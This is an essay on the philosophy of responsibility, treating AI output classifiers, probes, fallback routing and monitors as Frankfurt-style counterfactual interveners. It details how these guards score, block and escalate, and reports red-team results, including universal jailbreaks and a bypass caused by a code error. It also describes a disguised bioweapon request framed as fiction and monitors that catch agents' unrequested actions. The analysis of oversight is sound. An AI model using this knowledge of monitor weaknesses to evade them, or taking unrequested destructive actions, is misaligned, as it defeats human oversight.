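# Output Classifiers and Guard Models as Counterfactual Interveners in AI Systems

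## A model that refuses while a filter stands ready

Output classifiers and guard models are programs that check what an AI language model writes and can block it before it reaches the user. Companies use them as a backup to models they have already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Often the model refuses on its own, which leaves the filter nothing to block. The filter is then what philosophers call a *counterfactual intervener*, something that does nothing in the actual case but would have stepped in had an agent behaved differently. Since 1969, philosophers have argued about how the presence of such an intervener affects the agent's responsibility.

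Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, but disguises the request as a short story about a laboratory so that the input doesn't look suspicious. The language model refuses. A filter on the model's answers scans the refusal, scores it as harmless and lets it through. The filter played no part in the refusal, but if the model had started writing out a laboratory protocol, the filter would have cut it off and the user still would not have got it.

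The case is invented, but it uses real safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes two of the safeguards around Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each interaction and block the model when a request or an answer looks harmful.

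The *main model* is the language model that drafts the answer or action. A *guard* is any classifier, probe (a small detector that reads a model's internal activity) or second model that can block, alter or replace the main model's output. Users interact with the *guarded system*, which consists of the main model, its guards and any backup model.

A guarded system is a simple example of a compound AI system, a product built from several interacting models and programs. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of such systems, traces the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. It says that extra training does not make a model compound, because training only refines the model itself. By that test, a trained habit of refusing belongs to the main model, while a guard is an added component. Ordinary code connects the components, and *Design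 Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls this code the control logic. It determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how the results are combined. It can also check outputs and enforce limits on them.

Engineers train a single neural network by sending a correction signal backwards through all of its layers, but *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) points out that this signal cannot pass through the components of a compound system in the same way. Developers can also change the guards without changing the main model. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model sold under two names, and the version for vetted customers has looser safeguards in biology and, eventually, cybersecurity.

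### Jones and Black

The philosophical puzzle starts from the *principle of alternative possibilities*, according to which someone is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Most people accept this principle without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates its appeal with Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We blame Kurt, but the blame no longer seems fair once we learn that a bully forced him or a neurological disorder compelled him. The principle also implies that if the laws of nature fix everything anyone does, and nobody can ever do otherwise, then nobody is morally responsible for anything.

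Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false. He thought that cases like Kurt's combine two separate things. The bully makes it impossible for Kurt to leave the lunch alone, and the bully is also the reason Kurt takes it. Frankfurt wanted a case in which something removes the alternatives without helping to cause the act.

In Frankfurt's first attempt, a man decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible punishment unless he does it. The threat would have made him do it if he hadn't already decided to, but he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part. Frankfurt saw the obvious objection that the man could still have defied the threat and taken the punishment, so he changed the story.

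In the new version, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is excellent at telling what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one way and never before he chose the other. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against him, he will make Jones decide and act as Black wishes, by threat, potion, hypnosis or direct tampering with Jones's brain. (Frankfurt let readers pick whatever method they thought would remove the alternative.) But Jones, for reasons of his own, decides to do what Black wants and does it, so Black never intervenes.

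Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought he was plainly just as responsible as he would have been without Black. If Black were removed from the story, Jones would do the same thing for the same reasons. Black's presence therefore does not help explain why Jones acted, so Frankfurt saw no reason to consider it when judging him. He proposed replacing the old principle with a weaker one: people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

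Stories like this are now called Frankfurt cases. Frankfurt noted in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could play his role just as well, and so could natural forces with no design behind them.

### Where guards differ from Black

In the AI version of the story, the main model takes Jones's place, the guard takes Black's, and the act is the refusal. The main model refuses, but because the guard was ready to step in, the user would have got no dangerous help whatever the main model had drafted. The analogy is close enough to be worth pursuing, but it is inexact in two ways.

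Black would have used a potion or tampered with Jones's mind to make Jones *decide* differently. Most guards leave the main model's processing alone and act on its output. If the main model drafts a recipe for nerve gas and a guard deletes the draft, the model has still written the recipe. The guard removes the system's ability to deliver the recipe but not the main model's ability to write it.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a standard reply to Frankfurt called the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to choose wrongly, such as the twitch, and Jones could have produced that sign, so he had at least a thin alternative. Frankfurt's defenders can answer that a twitch is too slight to matter. That answer is harder to give for a guard that reads outputs, because the sign that triggers it may be a complete harmful answer. Anyone who says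 the main model "could not have done otherwise" therefore has to specify what it could not do, since it could have complied even though the guard would have kept its answer from reaching the user.

The other difference is that Black wants to bring about a particular act, whereas a guard is meant to prevent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can be responsible for omissions and consequences as well as actions (its example is a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown), and that the principle of alternative possibilities looks different in each case. A guard only stops certain material from getting out, so the main model can avoid triggering it by refusing curtly, refusing and suggesting a helpline, changing the subject or misreading the question. Even a perfect guard would therefore make it inevitable only that the user doesn't get the recipe, not that the model refuses.

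### Idle, blocking and substituting guards

Three situations are easy to confuse, and arguments about one of them often fail for the others.

In the idle case, the guard is on but does not fire because the main model has already refused. This is the Frankfurt case proper and the main subject here. Such cases are not rare. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages with its production guards turned off, and 94.67% of the responses did not facilitate the harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the figure was 99.53%. The main model produced those harmless answers with no guard behind it, which is about as close to Frankfurt's subtraction as an experiment can get. But the figures are averages over many prompts, so they don't show what produced any single refusal in a conversation where the guard was on. Real guards also lack Black's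 perfect judgement. Anthropic says that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes trick them, so "would have blocked" has to mean "would very probably have blocked".

In the blocking case, the guard fires and the exchange stops. The main model may have drafted something harmful by then, or it may have drafted nothing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside testers' difficulties with Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt first and that a flagged prompt never reached the model. A block of this kind should not be counted as a refusal by the main model, which never received the request.

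In the substituting case, the guard fires and a different model answers, which is called *fallback*. When a biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, a capable model that can give less help to someone with bad intentions (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Users then see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, but if they have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*). If the switch happens partway through an answer, the system keeps the text already sent and the second model continues the same reply (Bricken, Murag and Grace, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

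These cases can look alike from outside. Bricken and colleagues also explain that Anthropic's programming interface returns the same code, "refusal", whether the main model declined or a classifier blocked it. A separate field can name the classifier's category, but it may be empty. For a short time in June 2026, users had even less information because they could not see some of Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement posted by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologised for having launched the model this way and promised that flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to another model. A person who reads "I can't help with that" may therefore be reading a response from the main model, a guard or a substitute model.

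### What moved the model, and who answers for it

To ask why a model refused is to ask about its reasons, and "reason" has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that explain an act from reasons that justify it. In its example, Galahad is sticking pins in the flag of Paraguay because he hates Paraguayans and wishes to destroy them. This explains why he is doing it but doesn't show that it is a sensible or decent thing to do.

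An *explanatory reason* is what actually moved the agent. The risk of deaths is an excellent justification for refusing to help someone grow a dangerous virus, whether or not anything in the main model was sensitive to that risk. The explanatory reason could be some internal processing of the likely harm, or just a learned reaction to the word "virus". Both would produce the same refusal, but they would lead to different behaviour when a nurse asks an innocent question about viruses or a poisoner avoids the word.

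"Responsible" is ambiguous too. A cracked bolt is *causally* responsible for a bridge's collapse if the crack helped cause it, but we don't blame the bolt. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, being *morally* responsible means being a proper target of attitudes such as praise, blame, resentment and forgiveness. *Legal* responsibility depends on the law and can differ from moral responsibility. Suppose a mild provocation drives an emotionally disturbed man to kill. Under criminal law he is guilty of murder because a reasonable person would have ignored the provocation, even if someone judging him morally would make allowance for his condition.

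Frankfurt's conclusion was about moral responsibility, but he argued for it with a claim about explanation. He held that Black is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility because Black does not help to explain what Jones did. We can try applying this reasoning about explanation to machines without bringing in moral responsibility. An engineer can have good reason to ask whether a lift stopped on its ordinary brake or its emergency catch without supposing that either is morally responsible. Similarly, we can ask which component's process explains a refusal and leave open whether any AI system is a moral agent. The answer matters in practice because a main model that refuses by itself is safer to run without its guard than one that does not.

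### Four views of the idle guard

People who agree on all the facts of the idle case can still describe it in four ways. Those who follow Frankfurt, including later writers who tie responsibility to an agent's capacity to respond to reasons, will say that the refusal is the main model's own, because a guard that did nothing cannot have changed the process behind it. Kadri Vihvelin argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's story should not persuade anyone to drop the principle. Her position leaves room for a second, more suspicious view, that the main model may keep a disposition to give dangerous help that the guard merely stops from showing. Neil Levy argues in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that an intervener which never acts can still affect what an agent is capable of. His argument is easily extended to a third view,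 that the whole guarded system is what refuses. On the fourth view, the people who trained the main model, set the guard's threshold and sold the two together are responsible for what the system does and fails to do.

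## How guards read, block and replace a model's output

Which of these four views fits best depends partly on how the guard is built. A guard that reads the main model's finished text relates to that model differently from one that reads its internal processing or one that brings in a second model. The request from the opening example, which hides a question about growing a virus in a short story about a laboratory, passes through several points in a guarded system where a guard can act.

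### One exchange, from request to log

An input classifier can read the request before the main model produces any output. If the classifier scores the request as dangerous, the exchange stops or goes to another model. A request for a story may look innocent enough to get through.

The main model now writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of computation, each of which yields a long list of numbers called *activations*. A probe can read these numbers while the model is still writing. An output classifier reads the words as they come out. An exchange classifier reads them together with the request, which can change their meaning. For example, "Keep it warm overnight" is harmless advice about yoghurt but may be harmful advice about a pathogen.

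Most chat products *stream* their answers, showing each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. A guard therefore has to judge unfinished text, because if it waited for the full answer, the user would already have read everything. Even so, the user may have read the beginning of the answer before the guard intervenes.

The last opportunity to intervene comes after the conversation. Anthropic stores all traffic on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Reviewing logs can lead the company to improve a classifier, for instance, but it cannot take back an answer that the user has already read.

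Most of this machinery runs even when the main model refuses and the guard doesn't intervene.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's present guards extend a design that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The design starts from a *constitution*, a list in ordinary English of what the guard should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. The researchers' list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted half of the list, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

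Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the researchers had a language model write most of them. They used a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It wrote questions covering every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filtered out any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They also added harmless questions from contractors. What the guard treats as dangerous therefore depends on a list that people at Anthropic wrote. When a new danger comes up, they can edit the list and generate fresh examples.

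The classifiers are themselves language models, which the researchers trained further for this one job. The input classifier reads the whole request and gives a verdict. The output classifier has the harder task, since it must judge an answer that isn't finished. Each training example is an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful, given only the beginning. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise

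Loss = λ · L_text + Σ L_BCE( y, p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens) ), summed over T′ = 1 to T

L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Summing it over every position trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer as early as it can. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Including it keeps the classifier from drifting too far from what it learned as a language model.

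When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the stream. The guard acts on a forecast, as Black does when he sees Jones's face twitch, but the guard's evidence is part of the answer itself.

Whether a guard would have blocked an output depends on both its classifier's verdict and how quickly the surrounding code acts on it. During testing, one participant seemed to have beaten the system, but an investigation found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. An error in the surrounding code had let through up to 128 tokens after the flag.

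The 2025 results are dated, but they give an idea of how much the guards added. In the first trial, by Anthropic's count, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. In a public demonstration in February 2025, four of 339 participants got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions,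 one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The main model alone had refused only 14% of those 10,000 prompts, which included many of the most effective attacks of the time. In most of the test, then, the guard had to step in, as Black would. A guard is more often idle on plainer harmful requests, which a well-trained model usually refuses by itself.

### Exchange classifiers, a cascade and a probe

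The original output classifier read the answer without the request, and some answers look harmless out of context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then reads the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens as the main model produces them. This required no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

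The researchers measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half as many per query. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older design because a larger model had to read every answer.

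To reduce the cost, the researchers ran two classifiers in sequence, in a *two-stage cascade*. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges without disturbing users, because a flag only leads to a closer look. About a tenth of the traffic reached the larger classifier, and the cost fell by a factor of 5.4. Part of that saving came from a newer version of the larger classifier, which by itself cut the cost by a factor of three.

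The next saving came from the main model's activations, which the system has to compute anyway. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, gathered from all the layers, W is the list of weights and b is the constant. The result z is called a *logit*, which a standard function turns into a probability. A positive logit means that harm is more likely than not. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

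Such a simple device needed careful training. A single odd word can make the score jump, so the researchers averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens in training. (In use, the system keeps a running average in which recent tokens count for more.) The other difficulty was that a harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentences. If half of such answers turn out harmful, ordinary training teaches the probe to score the shared opening at fifty-fifty, even though there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers therefore gave each position t its own weight in the training penalty:

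w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all positions s

In this formula, z̄_t is the averaged logit at position t, and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The training loss gives most of the weight to positions where the probe confidently predicts harm. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score and still react when the answer turns dangerous. Training penalises confident false alarms heavily, which is sensible because a single false alarm in use would cut off a legitimate answer.

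The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe runs on every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, an external classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

This example uses the real weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the external classifier, with invented scores. If the probe gives 2 and the external classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, which still leans towards harm. If the external classifier gives −3 instead, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The external classifier therefore outweighs the probe only when its score is strong enough. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external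 classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

Slightly more than half of the final score's weight therefore goes to a measurement of the main model's internal state, which makes the guard more like Black than a filter on finished text would be.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a *shadow deployment*, in which a guard scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the external classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, so fewer than 1% of the exchanges sent to the classifier were flagged. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the first exchange classifier. A guard in shadow mode is not a counterfactual intervener, because it would have let through any answer the main model wrote.

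Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is a good result, but one finding is too few to show that the system is more robust than the plain two-stage cascade, in which testers found five in 569,000 queries. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the researchers suggest when they contrast their 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%. In their own comparison, the older design's rate was only 0.073% on production traffic, and the two intermediate systems' rates were slightly under 0.04%. The clearest gain is in computing, since the final system needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older design did.

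### OpenAI's layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses a similar combination for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection after the event.

The trained refusals have become more reliable. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same requests. It also trained a stricter refusal boundary into the model and switches it on for accounts it considers high-risk, so the model refuses requests from them that it would have answered for other users. A system outside the model thus changes how the model responds before it has drafted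 anything. Frankfurt's story has no counterpart to this, because Black stays out of Jones's deliberation unless he has to step in.

OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with two tiers of monitoring. In the first, fast classifiers scan every conversation, checking only whether it touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. Some of them read the model's activations. If any classifier fires, the conversation goes to a *safety reasoner*, a language model trained to identify which category of OpenAI's list of threats, if any, a response falls under. The safety reasoner blocks high-risk responses. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their own first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's looks for a subject. OpenAI's system could therefore send a student's ordinary homework on viruses to the safety reasoner simply because it is about biology.

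For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm and otherwise lets the stream continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. A pause that ends without a block falls between doing nothing and blocking, because the guard delays the main model's answer slightly but doesn't change it.

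The guards described so far deal with users who want something dangerous. OpenAI also runs a misalignment monitor for cases where the model, working as an agent with software tools, does something its user never asked for, such as deleting files. The monitor reads the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before acting), its actions and the conversation, and can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, users may be able to review what happened and resume, but a task the monitor stops in the developer interface cannot continue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's own good behaviour (alignment) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

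This monitor is a weaker intervener than Black because it runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, and OpenAI accepts that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through the developer interface, it can only send an alert and cannot pause anything, because the system cannot link separate calls into one task.

The offline layer deals with accounts. If an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand, and can ban the user. The company worries more about long projects than about one bad answer, because it expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated help with many steps.

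The system card also reports a test of the layers together by an outside tester, SecureBio. It found that the guarded Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio counted outright blocks together with answers that failed to help, so the percentages describe the guarded system and don't show how often the main model refused by itself.

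### Fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models share the same *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, but have different guards, as do the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic says that Fable 5, the version for everyone, keeps the company's existing classifiers that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. It adds new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry more broadly, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers) and work on building frontier AI models. Users could not see the classifier for frontier AI work at launch, but it has triggered fallback like the rest since a change that Anthropic recorded on 11 June.

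Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page for developers, describes Mythos as lacking the classifiers that decline requests to Fable. The launch post is more specific, saying that Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for partners who defend computer systems and plans a version for biologists that removes the biology safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. The same weights can therefore run under at least three different sets of safeguards.

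When one of Fable 5's new classifiers fires, the result depends on how the user reached the model. The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and tell the user which model it went to. By default, the main developer interface blocks the request and returns a refusal. Developers can then send the request to another model themselves or arrange for this in advance. Some other Claude interfaces always switch to another model and record an event each time. People who use another company's product built on Fable 5 depend on that company to pass on what the interface reports.

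Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, also for developers, describes how a developer can name up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order. If all of them decline, the user gets the last one's refusal. Only a classifier can trigger the switch to a fallback model, so a busy server doesn't trigger it, and a refusal that the main model writes itself presumably doesn't either.

This makes fallback different from Frankfurt's story, in which Black makes sure that Jones does the same thing whether or not Black steps in. With fallback, the result can depend on whether a classifier steps in. If Fable 5 refuses a question about viruses on its own, the user gets a refusal, but if it starts to answer and a classifier fires, the user may get an answer from Opus.

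When the fallback model continues a streamed reply that Fable 5 began, it receives the text already sent but not Fable 5's reasoning. The system inserts a marker where the fallback model takes over, for the developer's software to read. If the developer requested the whole reply at once, the system discards Fable 5's draft and the fallback model starts over.

For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go directly to the fallback model without running Fable 5. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*, and for now it applies only to non-streamed requests that specify a fallback model. Opus can therefore answer a harmless follow-up question because of a verdict on an earlier message. Fable 5 neither refused that question nor tried to answer it, so there is no decision of its own to explain. The reply contains no marker, because no model declined the request, but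 it still identifies the model that wrote it.

Fallback also changes what the product can do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing software exploits. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers kept routing those tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore states which configuration it used in each test. At launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity classifiers in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

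The guards have changed several times since. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that stopped over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It had initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, but according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), it now cut biology blocks by about 85%. Riskier work in fields like virology and toxicology still triggered blocks.

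Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same basic arrangement for the newest versions, which are again one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes in those two fields.

### The guards side by side

In the last column, "partly" means that a guard has its own learned weights but takes its input from the main model's activations.

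| Guard | What it reads | When it acts | What it does | Outside the main model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request | Before the main model answers | Blocks the request | Yes |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | At each token | Stops the stream | Yes |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | On the request, then as the answer streams | Blocks the request or stops the stream; in a cascade, the small one only escalates | Yes |
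| Linear probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | The main model's activations | Throughout the answer | Escalates to an external classifier and contributes to the final score | Partly |
| Activation classifier that pauses answers (OpenAI) | The main model's activations | When harmful content seems imminent | Pauses the stream until a separate check blocks or clears it | Partly |
| Topic classifiers (OpenAI) | Messages; for some classifiers, activations | During the conversation | Escalate to the safety reasoner | Yes for those that read text; partly for those that read activations |
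| Safety reasoner (OpenAI) | Conversations that another classifier has escalated | During the conversation | Blocks high-risk responses | Yes |
| Misalignment monitor (OpenAI) | Chain of thought, actions and conversation | Alongside the agent's work, sometimes after a harmful action | Pauses or ends the task, or sends an alert | Yes |
| Classifier with fallback (Anthropic) | The exchange with Fable 5 | Before or during the answer | Hands the request to another model, which answers or continues | Yes |
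| Log and account review | Stored conversations and patterns of use | Afterwards | Can lead to a ban or better classifiers; cannot recall an answer | Yes |

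## The view that an idle guard leaves the model's reasons untouched

Many of the guards in the table run throughout a refusal but don't intervene, because the scores stay low. John Martin Fischer, in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012), gives a version of Frankfurt's story that closely resembles this case. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain, and a computer uses it to monitor Jones for any sign that he will vote for someone other than Barack Obama. If the computer detects one, it will make him choose Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so the computer never intervenes. Fischer thinks Jones is responsible for his vote, just as he would have been without the chip.

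He generalizes Frankfurt's reasoning about Black into the principle that a fact irrelevant to explaining what someone did is also irrelevant to whether they are responsible for it.

The claim that an idle intervener explains nothing is, if anything, easier to accept for a language model than for Jones. If a guard reads only the main model's output and the model refuses a request, every number in the calculations that produced the refusal would have been the same with the guard switched off, provided that any random word choices also came out the same. Engineers can check this by running the model with and without the guard. Whatever led to the refusal was in those calculations, and the guard was not part of them. This assumes that the guard is separate from the model and that information about the guard doesn't change the model's behavior.

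Fischer's principle has apparent counterexamples. In one, which he takes from David Palmer's adaptation of a case by David Widerker, Jones breaks a promise for personal gain, knowing that this is wrong. The knowledge doesn't explain what he did, since he would have done it anyway, but it seems to make him more blameworthy. Fischer replies by separating the question of whether Jones is responsible for anything at all from the questions of what exactly he is responsible for and how much. He restricts the principle to the first question. On this narrower view, an idle guard can't stop the refusal from being the model's own, but it may still affect what else the model gets credit for, and how much.

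### Control without alternatives

Fischer and Mark Ravizza needed an account of what makes an action a person's own when that person had no alternative, so they distinguished two kinds of control. *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), a summary of their 1998 book, describes *regulative control* as a dual power that involves being able to act in more than one way. *Guidance control* doesn't require alternatives.

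Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, illustrates the difference between regulative and guidance control with a car. A driver steers to the right and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right whatever he did with the wheel. He lacks regulative control because he couldn't have taken the car anywhere else. But he still has guidance control, because he did steer it to the right and the fault played no part in the turn. In a variant, a driving instructor with a second set of controls would have taken over if the driver had tried to turn any other way. If the driver turns right without the instructor's help, he has still steered the car himself.

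On this account, an agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism, where "mechanism" means the way the action came about. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book that the publisher later put online, recall that their first sketch required only weak responsiveness to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) lay out the stronger, two-part version in *A Problem for Guidance Control*.

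*Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons. The mechanism must be regularly receptive, which means that in a range of possible situations where the same mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. If the same buyer would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, the mechanism is seriously defective, and we should doubt that the buyer is responsible for the purchase.

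*Reactivity* is the capacity to turn a recognised reason into action. Here Fischer and Ravizza require much less. There need only be one possible situation in which the agent sees a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They think reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. Many critics have rejected this claim, and it looks especially doubtful for language models, which may act on a consideration in one setting but not in another.

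The mechanism must also be the agent's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, this involves agents taking responsibility for the mechanism, partly by seeing themselves as the ones who act when it operates. It is unclear whether a language model can do this. A weaker condition, that the process runs in the main model and not in a guard or fallback model, is enough to decide which component produced a refusal but not to establish moral responsibility.

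In all of these hypothetical situations, Fischer and Ravizza hold the actual mechanism fixed. Fischer's example is Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks quickly and jumps in. If he had considered walking on, an irresistible feeling of guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. The guilt played no part in what happened, so we should judge Matthew by the quick thinking that did. By the same rule, what the whole guarded system would have done is beside the point when we judge a model's refusal. What matters is how the model's own process would have handled different reasons. (Levy, who argues that an idle intervener can change what an agent is capable of, would resist this rule.)

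Alison McIntyre thinks Fischer's rule is too generous. In her example, a guest at a dinner of the New York Entomological Society turns down fried crickets without much thought. If the guest had looked at them closely, overwhelming revulsion would have made eating them impossible. Fischer's rule makes the guest responsible for not eating the crickets, although there may be no situation in which this person, with this constitution, could have eaten them. McIntyre asks what entitles Fischer to subtract the revulsion. He answers that subtracting it would be cheating if he were trying to show that the guest *could* have eaten the crickets, but he is only examining the process that actually led to the refusal. I find no fault in that reply as applied to the guest's decision, but the example shows how much the rule lets us subtract. It would let us subtract a backup reaction trained into the main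 model itself, just as it does an external classifier, so long as the reaction stayed idle.

### Varying the reasons in a request

Based on this rule, researchers could run an experiment with the guard switched off, so that only the main model's process determines the answer. They would rewrite the request to change the reasons for and against helping, then check whether the answer changes with those reasons.

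Suppose the model refused a request for a story in which a technician explains, step by step, how to grow a dangerous virus. One rewrite drops the story and the word "virus" but still asks for the dangerous steps. A model that responds to the danger should refuse this too. Another rewrite keeps the laboratory, the technician and the word, but only asks for a scene in which the technician drops a flask and panics. The model should write this one, because there is no longer a good reason to refuse. A series of requests can also increase the danger gradually, like the ticket price. If the model refuses to help with a moderately dangerous organism and then helps with a deadlier one, its pattern of refusals is as odd as the concertgoer's. If it notes the danger in its written reasoning but still provides the steps, it seems to be receptive to the reason without reacting to it.

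The harmless versions of a request matter as much as the harmful ones. Responding to reasons includes being able to do otherwise when there is good reason to, which for a model that refuses means being able to help. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests without responding to any reasons.

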